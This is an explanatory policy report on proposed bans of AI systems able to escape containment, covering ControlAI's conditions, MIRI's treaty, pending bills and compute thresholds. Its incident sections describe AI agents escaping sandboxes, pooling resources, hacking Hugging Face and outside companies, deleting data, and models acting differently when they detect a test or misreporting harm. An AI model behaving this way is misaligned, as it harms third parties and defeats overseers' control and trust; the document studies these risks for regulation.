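# Banning AI that can escape containment, and enforcing the ban on secret, open-source and foreign projects

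## What would a ban on AI that can escape prohibit?

A breakout ban is a proposed rule that would outlaw artificial intelligence (AI) systems able to escape the computing environment in which their operators keep them, even if they have never tried to. The idea comes from campaigners and researchers who expect AI to overtake people at most intellectual work, a stage they call superintelligence, and who doubt that anyone will know how to control it by then. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on related bills in the United States and the United Kingdom that would outlaw superintelligence, and linked them to growing fear of AI escaping human control.

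### Basic terms

An AI model's containment is the set of technical limits its operator places on which machines it runs on, which networks it can reach and what it has permission to do there. Breakout means getting past these limits without authorisation. A model has broken out if it reaches the internet from an environment its operators meant to seal, but not if an engineer deliberately connects it. This has already happened. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* discusses a July 2026 case in which an OpenAI agent got from a closed research environment to the live servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

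Training a model produces its weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model or train it further to change its behaviour. Some developers keep their weights private and sell access to the model. Others publish them, which makes the model open-weight. People often loosely call such models "open-source". Andrea Miotti, the founder and director of the campaign group ControlAI, objected to that usage in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. Miotti said that few of the most powerful models carry a real open-source licence, and that few people who download one have the computing power to reproduce it from scratch.

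Two units measure that computing power. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total FLOP in a training run measures how much computing went into the model. An H100-equivalent is the amount of hardware that performs as well as one H100, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that campaigns to stop superintelligence, puts the H100 at 990 trillion operations a second in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. At that rate, one chip would need about 320 years to perform 10^25 operations, the amount of training above which ControlAI would require a licence. Ten thousand chips would need under twelve days at peak speed, and somewhat longer in practice.

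### ControlAI's breakout condition

The clearest proposal for a breakout ban is *A Narrow Path*, which ControlAI published in 2024 and revised in 2025. In the first of its three phases, countries pass laws that should keep anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. In the second, they set up international institutions so that rivalry between states does not undo those laws. Scientists would wait until the third phase to work towards very powerful AI that stays under human control. Miotti explained that the planners chose a definite figure, twenty years, to make themselves check whether their measures together would hold for that long.

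The first phase rests on four safety conditions.

- AI systems may not improve other AI systems. ControlAI limits this to what it calls "found systems", meaning those that come out of mathematical optimisation and not out of code that people write by hand.
- AI systems may not be capable of breaking out of their environment.
- AI systems may not be "unbounded". A developer must be able to show in advance what a system will not do. Miotti's easy example was a network that has only ever seen cancer scans and can safely be assumed unable to hack anything. For a general-purpose model the developer would have to find some other proof, for instance that the training data contained no chemistry.
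- AI systems may not become so generally intelligent that they surpass people across the board.

Miotti defended the breakout condition on the grounds that other safeguards depend on containment. A regulator can limit what a model may do, monitor it and keep a way to shut it down, but these measures work only while the model stays where its operators put it. Miotti compared a model that can leave to a prisoner who can open the cell door. The condition on AI improving AI has the same rationale, since a system that grows fast enough will outgrow whatever limits its makers set.

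This is a good argument for treating containment as necessary, but Miotti's word "nullify" is too strong. An escaped model still needs hardware to run on, and the owners of that hardware may notice it. Refusal habits trained into the weights stay with the model wherever it is copied. Licensing rules act on developers before any model exists, so a later escape does not cancel them. Escape does remove the operator's own ability to monitor and stop the system, which most company safety plans rely on.

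The interviewer, Gus Docker, asked why a law is needed when no company wants its model to escape. Miotti answered that wide access and few restrictions make a system more useful in the short run, and that competition pushes firms to grant them. The rule would therefore have to be compulsory, and developers would have to prove that they were not building models that can escape. A developer that discovered this ability in a model would have to remove or constrain it, and if it could do neither, the model should not exist.

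Outside inspectors, rather than the companies themselves, would judge compliance, using clear rules set by third parties. Miotti argued for this by citing OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that got past one layer of its boundaries during a security exercise but never left the server. Observers disagreed about whether this counted as breaking out, and Miotti took the disagreement as a reason for such rules. Miotti said borderline cases under the condition on AI improving AI could go to the courts, which would presumably also make the final decision on breakout.

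ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for governments, proposes a national regulator to enforce the conditions. It would license large training runs, large data centres and applications that build on a licensed model. The four prohibitions would apply even to models too small to need a licence. If a developer broke them, the regulator could withdraw licences, delete the AI systems and pursue criminal charges. A safety board would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown. The American edition assigns the regulator's role to the AI Safety Institute, then the government's testing body, and proposes to fund it through fees on the companies it regulates.

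The breakout clause in the brief prohibits systems that can escape their "designated environments". It also prohibits systems from accessing outside systems or networks, "even with authorisation", where the regulator judges the degree or scope of access unsafe. A strict regulator could therefore forbid an assistant whose owner has freely given it an email account, a payment card and a web browser, even though it has not escaped from anything. Such products are now common, so the clause's effect would depend heavily on how the regulator used its discretion.

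Early critics mostly objected to things other than the breakout condition. In *Note 1*, the blogger starship006 (2024) called the safety conditions fairly costly and expected the measures behind them to be unpopular. In the discussion under the announcement of *A Narrow Path*, one commenter wanted to drop the condition on AI improving AI and keep the other three, including the one on breakout. When ControlAI's representatives replied that "found systems" cover only a small subset of AI activity, another reader pointed out that the term includes ChatGPT and nearly every other useful model at the time.

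### Four kinds of rule

ControlAI's documents contain two different bans. In its general brief, ControlAI proposes forbidding systems that are able to escape, but in the British edition it wrote only that systems "must not escape". The British wording bans the act of escaping rather than the ability, so a developer could build and run a model that is able to escape, and would break the law only if it did. An escape is much easier to prove than an ability to escape, because it leaves evidence that an unused ability does not. But a ban on the act is broken only once a model has escaped, and a fine would not recover weights that the model had already copied to machines nobody can identify.

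The capability ban is meant to work before any such loss, but whether a model can escape depends on its containment as well as on the model. The same weights might escape a carelessly configured test machine but not a hardened one. Miotti left it open for a company to either remove the ability from the model or build an environment that holds it. If good containment is enough to comply, the ban becomes a duty to contain, and very capable models stay lawful for developers who contain them well. A stricter ban would cover any model with the skills to defeat ordinary containment, wherever it runs. It would rule out more useful AI, because those skills overlap heavily with the ones cybersecurity firms want. But only the stricter ban would still cover a model after its weights were stolen or publicly released, since anyone who copies the weights gets the skills without the containment.

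In March 2024, before ControlAI proposed its rule, Chinese and Western researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao agreed on several red lines at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing. One was that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This rule is also about capability, and it partly overlaps with a breakout ban. A model could copy itself without leaving its containment, or break out without making a copy. Both rules cover the case that worries people most, a model that can send its own weights to outside machines and run there.

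The Global Call for AI Red Lines brought the subject to the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. Its signatories urged governments to agree on international red lines, with means of enforcement, by the end of 2026, but left the choice of lines to governments. The organisers' examples included prohibitions on self-replication without human authorisation and on particular uses of AI. The call gave regulators no test for deciding whether a given model had crossed a line.

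A duty to contain regulates the operator rather than the model. The operator must keep the system within certain limits, and weak security breaks the rule even if nothing escapes. Biosafety law treats laboratories similarly. This is the least disruptive option for governments because it lets companies build models of any strength. It assumes that inspectors can visit the operator and that containment can keep up as models become more capable.

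The remaining kind of ban is on superintelligence itself, and most of the political effort of the past year has gone into it. The best-known proposal is a short statement from October 2025. Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* summarised it as demanding that no one develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. A signatory writing for RUSI, a British defence institute, counted more than 800 prominent names besides Bengio and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The statement specifies no test, enforcer or penalty. It also would not cover most breakouts, because a model can escape a research environment long before it outperforms humanity, as the OpenAI agent did in July 2026.

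MIRI's draft treaty is the most detailed text of this type. It defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely run that test, and the drafters did not build the treaty around it. Instead they added a presumption: anyone who develops AI beyond the treaty's limits and without authorisation counts as trying to build superintelligence. In practice, then, the prohibition falls on training runs, chips and certain kinds of research, which inspectors have some hope of measuring. A model's ability to escape plays no part in deciding whether it is legal. (The notes to the treaty do mention "breakout", but in the arms-control sense of someone dashing for the forbidden technology.)

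Each member state would have to stop such work within its borders and help, or at least not hinder, reasonable measures against it elsewhere. Only members could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. The drafters wanted more than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty provides, because India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite it, and in their view even one superintelligence anywhere would be too many. A new International Superintelligence Agency, modeled on the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, would run the system. Five of the fifteen seats on its council would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and a majority of the council could order an inspection of a suspected violator. In an emergency, the agency's head could tighten the technical limits immediately, but the change would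 lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

MIRI presents all this as an illustration. The drafters say they are not policymakers or experts in international law, and that their numbers are guesses. They also concede that a new way of building AI that relied less on specialised chips would require revising the treaty and might make it substantially harder to enforce.

### The law in late 2026

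The laws in force or about to take effect are far milder. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. An Illinois law that starts the same month will add independent audits from 2028. In the European Union, a code of practice explains how makers of the most capable general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act, including assessing loss-of-control risks. The EU's reporting rules do mention escape. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, official guidelines list the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's parameters, roughly copying its weights out of a secure environment, as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach.

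All four come closest to a weak duty to contain, because the developer largely writes its own standard and then reports on it. None of them makes it an offence to build or hold a model that can break out. No other jurisdiction appears to have such an offence either, although the evidence for this is indirect. When the podcaster Robert Wiblin presented a 2026 study of whether AI models could run unauthorised copies of themselves or other rogue operations inside the companies that made them, he said that no existing regulation set out to measure this. A law that banned the ability would have needed a way to measure it.

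The pending bills would change this, mostly by banning superintelligence. In the United States, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, define the banned technology in two ways. The first definition covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes undermining the US government. A new federal agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from other advanced models, and the bill gives two examples, subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. A model without those two abilities would struggle to escape containment, so this provision may be closer to a ban on escape than the main prohibition is. Individuals would face up to twenty years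 in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, but noted that several current employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it.

The British bill, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, also addresses breakout indirectly. The draft from before its introduction defines superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage national security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. It also lists "precursor skills" that suggest a system is approaching superintelligence. One of these is the ability to gain unauthorised access to computer systems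 or networks without meaningful human direction, which is very close to the ability to break out. Work designed to materially improve such a skill would count as facilitating superintelligence, and good intentions would be no defence. The bill might well cover a company that trained a model to autonomously find weaknesses in its clients' networks.

Under the draft, individuals could go to prison for life. Companies could pay £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and courts would have to order the weights and every copy or backup destroyed, unless investigators needed them as evidence. The bill is unlikely to become law. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, and Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that these very rarely pass. The government will not support it, though *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent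 AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring narrower measures on national security. Sobel has also proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the amendment could put the first legal definition of superintelligence on the statute book, and that definition includes the ability to "escape human oversight".

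These rules depend on the authorities knowing about a developer and being able to reach it, which leaves three gaps. A secret project doesn't apply for a licence or admit inspectors, so no outsider tests its models for the ability to escape. An open project can't control copies of its weights once it has published them, and a court can order the destruction only of copies within its jurisdiction. In *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier wrote that open models were less than a year behind the leading private ones and concluded that any ban would at best buy a short delay. Finally, an agreement doesn't bind a country that never joins it, and Schneier also observed that there is no world government to impose limits on the companies that build these systems.

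## How would a regulator know that a system can escape?

A ban on systems that can escape would be difficult to apply even to a company that handed over its model and answered every question. The regulator would have to determine whether the model can escape, and the answer would depend on how strong the containment is, which tools the model has and how hard the testers try to elicit the ability. The regulator also couldn't test the model until it had been trained, so it would find the ability only after the banned system existed.

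Several incidents in 2026 show how these problems would arise in practice. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models caused the incidents. However, OpenAI let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate its case, and Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to its records.

### The 2026 incidents

In July, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could attack software. It relaxed its usual safeguards for the test but meant to keep the models off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got out without being told to, broke into parts of the company's own research infrastructure, and then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

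An agent had escaped before the July attack, reaching the internet without permission on 26 May while OpenAI was training a group of new research models. In early July the security team repaired a service that the agents had disrupted, without realising that containment had failed, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, and the company connected it to the attack the next day.

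This was a breakout by any definition. Bans on escaping and on the ability to escape would both have applied from May, though nobody yet knew that the models had the ability. It is less clear whether OpenAI would have breached a duty to contain them. It had tested and validated the environment, and the agents got through flaws that were unknown at the time, which suggests reasonable care. But an inspector could fairly fault the company because one internal team had noticed the unauthorised internet access in late May, and the people who led the response in July never learned of its significance.

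Senator Bernie Sanders cited the attack when he announced his bill, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). But the bill's main prohibition, on superintelligence, might not have covered the model responsible.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search about 141,000 transcripts from its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic missed a fourth incident, from January, in that search and described it in September, along with a longer analysis of the first three.

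- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and went on to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had a similar name to the fictional target in its exercise. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model broke into several outside accounts and stopped once it realised that they were real.
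- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task.

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, described both these cases and OpenAI's as escapes in *AISN #78*. The word fits OpenAI's case much better. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open, so the models had no working barrier to get past. Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

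A company charged under a ban on escaping could therefore plausibly argue that nothing had escaped. A duty to contain would clearly have applied, since the containment was missing, and ControlAI's broader clause might have applied too, since it also covers unsafe access to outside systems. The incidents do not show whether the models could have broken out of a properly contained environment. Anthropic later built simulated tests, including tasks that a model could finish only by probing or breaking through its boundary. Of the models tested, Mythos 5 was the most willing to leave its environment or attack outsiders.

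In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported another case of Mythos 5 taking unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the testers had deliberately given it internet access. The model therefore misbehaved somewhere it was allowed to be. Of the rules proposed so far, only ControlAI's power to forbid unsafe access "even with authorisation" would plainly have covered this case.

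### The same model can pass or fail

Companies and government institutes already test whether models can escape a confined environment. The difficulty is using the results to judge what a model can do in general.

The OpenAI case shows how much a test's result depends on its set-up. The environment had passed its checks, and a regulator who relied on them would have concluded in April that it was secure. Testing one isolated agent would also have understated the danger. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they found ways to share discoveries and pool their computing power. OpenAI judged that this took them well beyond what any single agent might have achieved.

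Whether a test reveals that a system can escape also depends on how hard the system works at its tasks. The agents behind the attack had used exceptionally large amounts of computing to reason, and some tried riskier strategies the longer they worked. They were also stuck. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises in the test, and 93% of the exercises the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. A regulator who gave the model an hour and a set of solvable problems might have seen nothing unusual.

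A regulator must also decide which version of a system to test. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the ordinary ChatGPT product, even though the weights were the same. But a capability ban covers what a model can do, not what it tends to do, so a regulator enforcing one should test the version with the safeguards off. The bill from Sanders and Casar supports this approach, because it also covers systems that someone could "easily" modify to show the banned capability. Almost any safeguard outside the weights is easy to remove, so under a strict reading of the bill, a developer would get little credit for careful deployment.

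A successful escape proves that the model could defeat that particular containment, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't. If testers run a model *n* times independently and it never escapes, they can be about 95% confident that its true escape rate under those conditions is below 3/*n*. Three thousand runs without an escape would show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below about one in a thousand. A model just under that rate would still escape about a thousand times in a million runs. Large developers work at that scale. Anthropic's second search for incidents covered about 481 million transcripts. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours each, so 3,000 tests of that length would take at least 30,000 hours of model time, though many could run in parallel.

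### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. If it holds back, it will look less capable than it is. The test could instead overstate the danger if the model attacks freely because it treats the environment as simulated.

Anthropic had this problem when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident in simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. On the real internet they might have stopped, or they might have persuaded themselves that it was fake, as Mythos 5 apparently did. When Anthropic replayed the original incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly continued. It stopped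 only when the evidence that they were real was unambiguous.

Asking a model is not a reliable way to find out whether it can escape. Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers about whether it might have caused harm, and was more likely to say it might have when told that no outside observer would see its replies.

A pass mark, such as escaping in at most 1% of official tests, would not rule out models that can escape, because a model that behaved well whenever it noticed it was being tested would still pass. Developers would also have a strong incentive to train models to stop at the boundary in tests like the official ones, and good results would then be weak evidence of how the models behave in unfamiliar situations. Testers can get a better measure of a model's ability by training a copy to try as hard as it can to escape, but for a while they will then have a system that is better at escaping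 than the one under review. More realistic tests also help, up to a point, but the most realistic test has the real internet on the other side of the barrier, so it risks the kind of escape the ban is meant to prevent.

Anthropic has acknowledged that its pre-release tests did not predict misbehaviour this severe, partly because it had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no legitimate solution. It has since added one, but it still regards building tests that predict a model's behaviour in real use as an unsolved research problem. A regulator with fewer staff and less access to the model would be unlikely to do better soon.

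### Testing comes after training

Even a perfect test would come late if regulators ran it only on finished models. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet during training. A ban on developing such systems could also discourage companies from testing, because a company that tests thoroughly may discover that it has already broken the law, while one that doesn't can claim ignorance. The law would therefore have to make testing compulsory and protect developers who promptly report what they find. Andrea Miotti's version of the rule is compatible with such protection, since it lets a developer remove or constrain the ability before having to get rid of the model.

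Much existing legislation would require checks even later. A Senate bill from 2025 would make government testing a condition of deploying an advanced system, with fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. That condition might not apply to a research model that its developer never planned to deploy. In *Control Failure*, Dillingham, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, made this objection to every scheme that clears models before release, because the most capable and least restricted versions exist inside the companies first. Dillingham also criticised a draft House bill that would have auditors visit twice a year, and called for continuous monitoring instead. The dates from July support this, because 54 days passed between the first unauthorised internet access and OpenAI's alarm, so the whole episode could have fallen between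 two audits.

Sanders and Casar would have their new agency monitor leading systems at every stage, and would pause advanced development until the agency's rules were ready. Monitoring would shorten the delay between a system gaining the ability to escape and the regulator detecting it, but wouldn't remove it, because a monitor can detect an ability only once training has produced it.

Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, relies mainly on conduct. The triggers publicised by the Office of Representative Lieu, one of its two sponsors, include an AI's efforts to hide its capabilities or evade shutdown, loss-of-control scenarios, and conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. The Homeland Security secretary would decide when to order a model slowed or stopped. As with a ban on the act of escaping, these triggers are easier to prove than an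 ability, but they usually come too late. They would work better alongside a capability rule that restricts what developers build. The conduct rule would then deal with models that the tests misjudge.

### Putting the line into law

Lawyers also object to bans defined by an outcome. A rule against AI that "could cause extinction" names the harm legislators fear, but a developer can't check a model against it and a prosecutor can't prove a breach before the harm occurs. Company lawyers will look for the narrowest reading. American courts can also refuse to enforce a criminal law so vague that people can't tell what it forbids, and long prison sentences make a challenge on those grounds more likely. The Frontier Act, a House bill that would let the government suspend models posing an "imminent catastrophic risk", has some of this weakness, though suspending a model requires less proof than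 jailing its maker.

"Able to escape" is a better test than "able to cause extinction", because an escape is a smaller event that people can stage and observe. The test still leaves open which containment the system must escape, which tools it may use and how many attempts it gets. A workable statute would have to specify these or authorise a regulator to do so.

Supporters of a ban can reply that law often deals with this problem by listing precursors. The American assault weapons ban of 1994 named models, described features and limited new magazines to ten rounds, rather than simply outlawing guns suited to mass killing. The Sanders and Casar bill would similarly prohibit both superintelligence and systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions, according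 to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The 2025 Senate bill also defines "loss-of-control scenario" and "scheming behavior", according to its text on Congress.wiki.

The reply is a good one, but the comparison with weapons makes it look stronger than it is. An inspector can count the rounds in a magazine but can't count a capacity to deceive, which a chatbot that bluffs well at cards arguably already has. Unless the regulator sets a level for each item, the list would ban most current models, and setting those levels would again require tests. Lists also miss things. Critics of the 1994 US assault weapons ban complained that many of the features it listed were cosmetic, while powerful semi-automatic hunting rifles stayed legal.

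The most useful precursor for a breakout ban is probably the one in the British bill, which is gaining unauthorised access to computer systems without meaningful human direction. The OpenAI agents used this skill, and testers can score it by counting how many of a fixed set of exercises a model completes. The score would depend on the time and tools the model is given, but a statute could fix both.

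If a regulator publishes its test exercises, developers can train their systems for them. Under a US order from June 2026, agencies including the National Security Agency are to develop a secret benchmark that decides which models count as "frontier" in a voluntary programme, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. Secrecy may be acceptable there, but it would be unfair in a criminal ban because developers could not know which systems were banned. Participants in the US programme may ask in advance whether a model they are working on is likely to count as "frontier", and a ban with secret tests would need to give developers at least that option.

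The bills to ban superintelligence assume that the word means AI well beyond today's, but even a carefully chosen term can lose its meaning. On 29 September 2026, six days after Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the order applies the new name to whatever US law already defines as AI. That definition could cover a spam filter.

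The order does not change the bills, which carry their own definitions, and it exempts existing rules and contracts. But it gave the president's science adviser sixty days to draft a definition for Congress and to consider whether that definition should replace the one in statute. That period ended on 28 November, and no draft appears to have been published. If Congress adopted the order's meaning, a later law that banned "super intelligence" without defining it would cover all AI. No government would enforce that, so officials would have to decide which systems to apply the ban to. A ban can avoid this by stating its threshold in its own text, whatever it calls the technology.

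### Developers who submit nothing

These difficulties all arise when the regulator has a model to test. A covert project would not submit one, so better tests, clearer definitions and more frequent audits would make no difference to it. Strict tests and audits might even encourage a developer who expected to fail them to work in secret. If an anonymous developer posts a model's weights online, the regulator can download and test the model but cannot order the developer to fix it, and other people can alter their copies after the test.

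The July attack suggests that escapes would be an unreliable way to find hidden projects. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it without naming a culprit. Four days later, OpenAI found through its own investigation that it was linked to the attack, and then told Hugging Face and the public. A covert developer would have kept quiet. To find a hidden project before its model escapes, the authorities would have to look for what it needs to train the model, which is why most proposals also limit computing power.

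## Why do the proposals limit computing power, and how long do such limits work?

A developer can calculate how much computing a training run will take before it starts, but nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives this as the reason to limit floating-point operations (FLOP) rather than capability. Training an ordinary language model takes roughly six FLOP per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in its training text. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens would therefore take about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer would know that this is just below a limit of 10^25, and a regulator could check the calculation.

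Training also needs physical hardware. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that large amounts of computing power are scarce and expensive, like enriched uranium, whereas software costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders easily. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch AI chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of the chips, so governments have a few obvious places to intervene. A compute limit also doesn't require anyone to predict the specific danger, whereas tests for dangerous abilities can miss dangers nobody thought to test for, as Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues argue in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025).

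Aguirre calls compute a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Compute is an even weaker guide to whether a model can escape, because escaping takes particular skills. A huge weather model might exceed the limit without being able to hack anything, while a much smaller model trained on hacking exercises might escape. MIRI would allow exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology, which helps with harmless large models, but dangerous small ones would still fall below the limit.

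### The proposed thresholds

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware internationally and finds that four set compute thresholds. MIRI's figures come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues that is separate from MIRI's annotated treaty.

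| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence, reporting or monitoring above | Limits on hardware or speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 operations a second, ban above 10^19 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Regulation above 10^18 operations a second, ban above 10^20 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None set | None set |
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents |

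Two entries depend on interpretation. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 only as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap and Barten class it as a ban, which is probably what Al Ramiah's group intended, since Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers. Koopmanschap and Barten also class Aguirre's lower threshold as licensing, although Aguirre mainly asks developers to report runs above it.

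Governments have already used similar thresholds in rules that did not ban training models above them. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on makers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and a US export framework from the end of the Biden administration set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP (Kumar and Manning, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, 2025).

The computing limits in the table differ by a factor of a thousand, mainly because nobody knows how much computing it would take to build superintelligence. Aguirre chose a cap above any model trained by March 2025, which would stop further growth in scale. MIRI chose one below the leading models, and compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. A training run at MIRI's limit would cost about a million dollars. The open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took four to five times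 as much computing. MIRI accepts that even this limit is a gamble. Its proposal would also let people keep using models made before the agreement, so the models that broke into outside systems in 2026 would remain legal.

The limits on speed restrict how much hardware anyone can use at once. *A Narrow Path* would require a licence at about 100 H100 chips and ban the use of about 10,000 or more, assuming the chips run at their rated speed. Aguirre's equivalent thresholds are about 1,000 and 100,000 chips, and they cover running a model as well as training it, to keep AI from operating too fast for people to follow. A speed limit also gives inspectors a long time to notice a training run, because a data centre at the maximum speed in *A Narrow Path* would need just over three years to reach 10^27 FLOP.

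### How many chips a run needs

The total computing in a training run is the product of four numbers:

FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so 40% is a reasonable figure for a large run. At that rate, an H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and 10,000 of them do 4 × 10^18. They reach 10^25 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. In the same time, 1,000 chips would reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, and a million would reach 10^27.

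A developer can also use fewer chips for longer. About 800 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in a year. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s, the largest cluster it would leave unmonitored, would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP if every chip ran at its rated speed throughout. At 40% utilisation, they would need almost five years. But at that rate they would pass MIRI's lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days, so compliance with the duty to declare runs of that size would depend largely on the developer's honesty.

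### What happens as methods improve

These calculations hold only for today's methods. Researchers keep finding better ways to design models, prepare data and run training, so developers can reach the same capability with less computing power. This algorithmic progress steadily weakens any fixed threshold.

Scher and colleagues use an older estimate, that the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. A newer estimate, from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, is around sixfold, according to Epoch AI's summary of the same name. They built a statistical model that puts AI systems and tests on one numerical scale, to compare systems that had never taken the same test. They then measured how much of the growth in capability came from growth in training compute and attributed the rest to better software.

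At that rate, the requirement falls 36-fold in two years. A job that now takes 29 days on 10,000 H100s would then take 29 days on about 280, or a year on 22. Under the threefold estimate, finishing the job in 29 days would still take about 1,100 chips. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, proposes a far higher rate for developers matching a capability that someone else has already reached. A critic replied that this result depends on a few unusually inefficient models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, so it's a poor basis for policy.

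The figure of 280 chips assumes that the trend continues and that the developer knows the best methods, which leading companies increasingly keep to themselves. It also assumes that the improvements work in a small run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites evidence that the benefits of several of the most important advances depend on scale. Some help much more in a very large run, so a developer with a few hundred chips may not get the full 36-fold saving. Two years is therefore closer to the early end of the range.

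A sudden advance could shorten the time that limits on computing power work. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computing requirement about sevenfold on its own, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. They worry more about such jumps than about steady progress, because a regulator would have little warning.

Regulators could keep lowering the threshold as training becomes more efficient. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a panel of experts that meets regularly and reduces the limit whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less computing than before. The European Commission can already revise its threshold without a full vote of the European Parliament. To keep up with sixfold annual progress, a regulator would have to cut the limit tenfold about every 15 months. A ban at 10^25 would fall to about 10^23 in two years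 and seven months, an amount of computing that 100 H100s can do in 29 days. The system would then have to cover many universities and ordinary companies, and hidden sites of that size are much harder to find than large ones. Each revision would also come after someone had shown that the more efficient method works.

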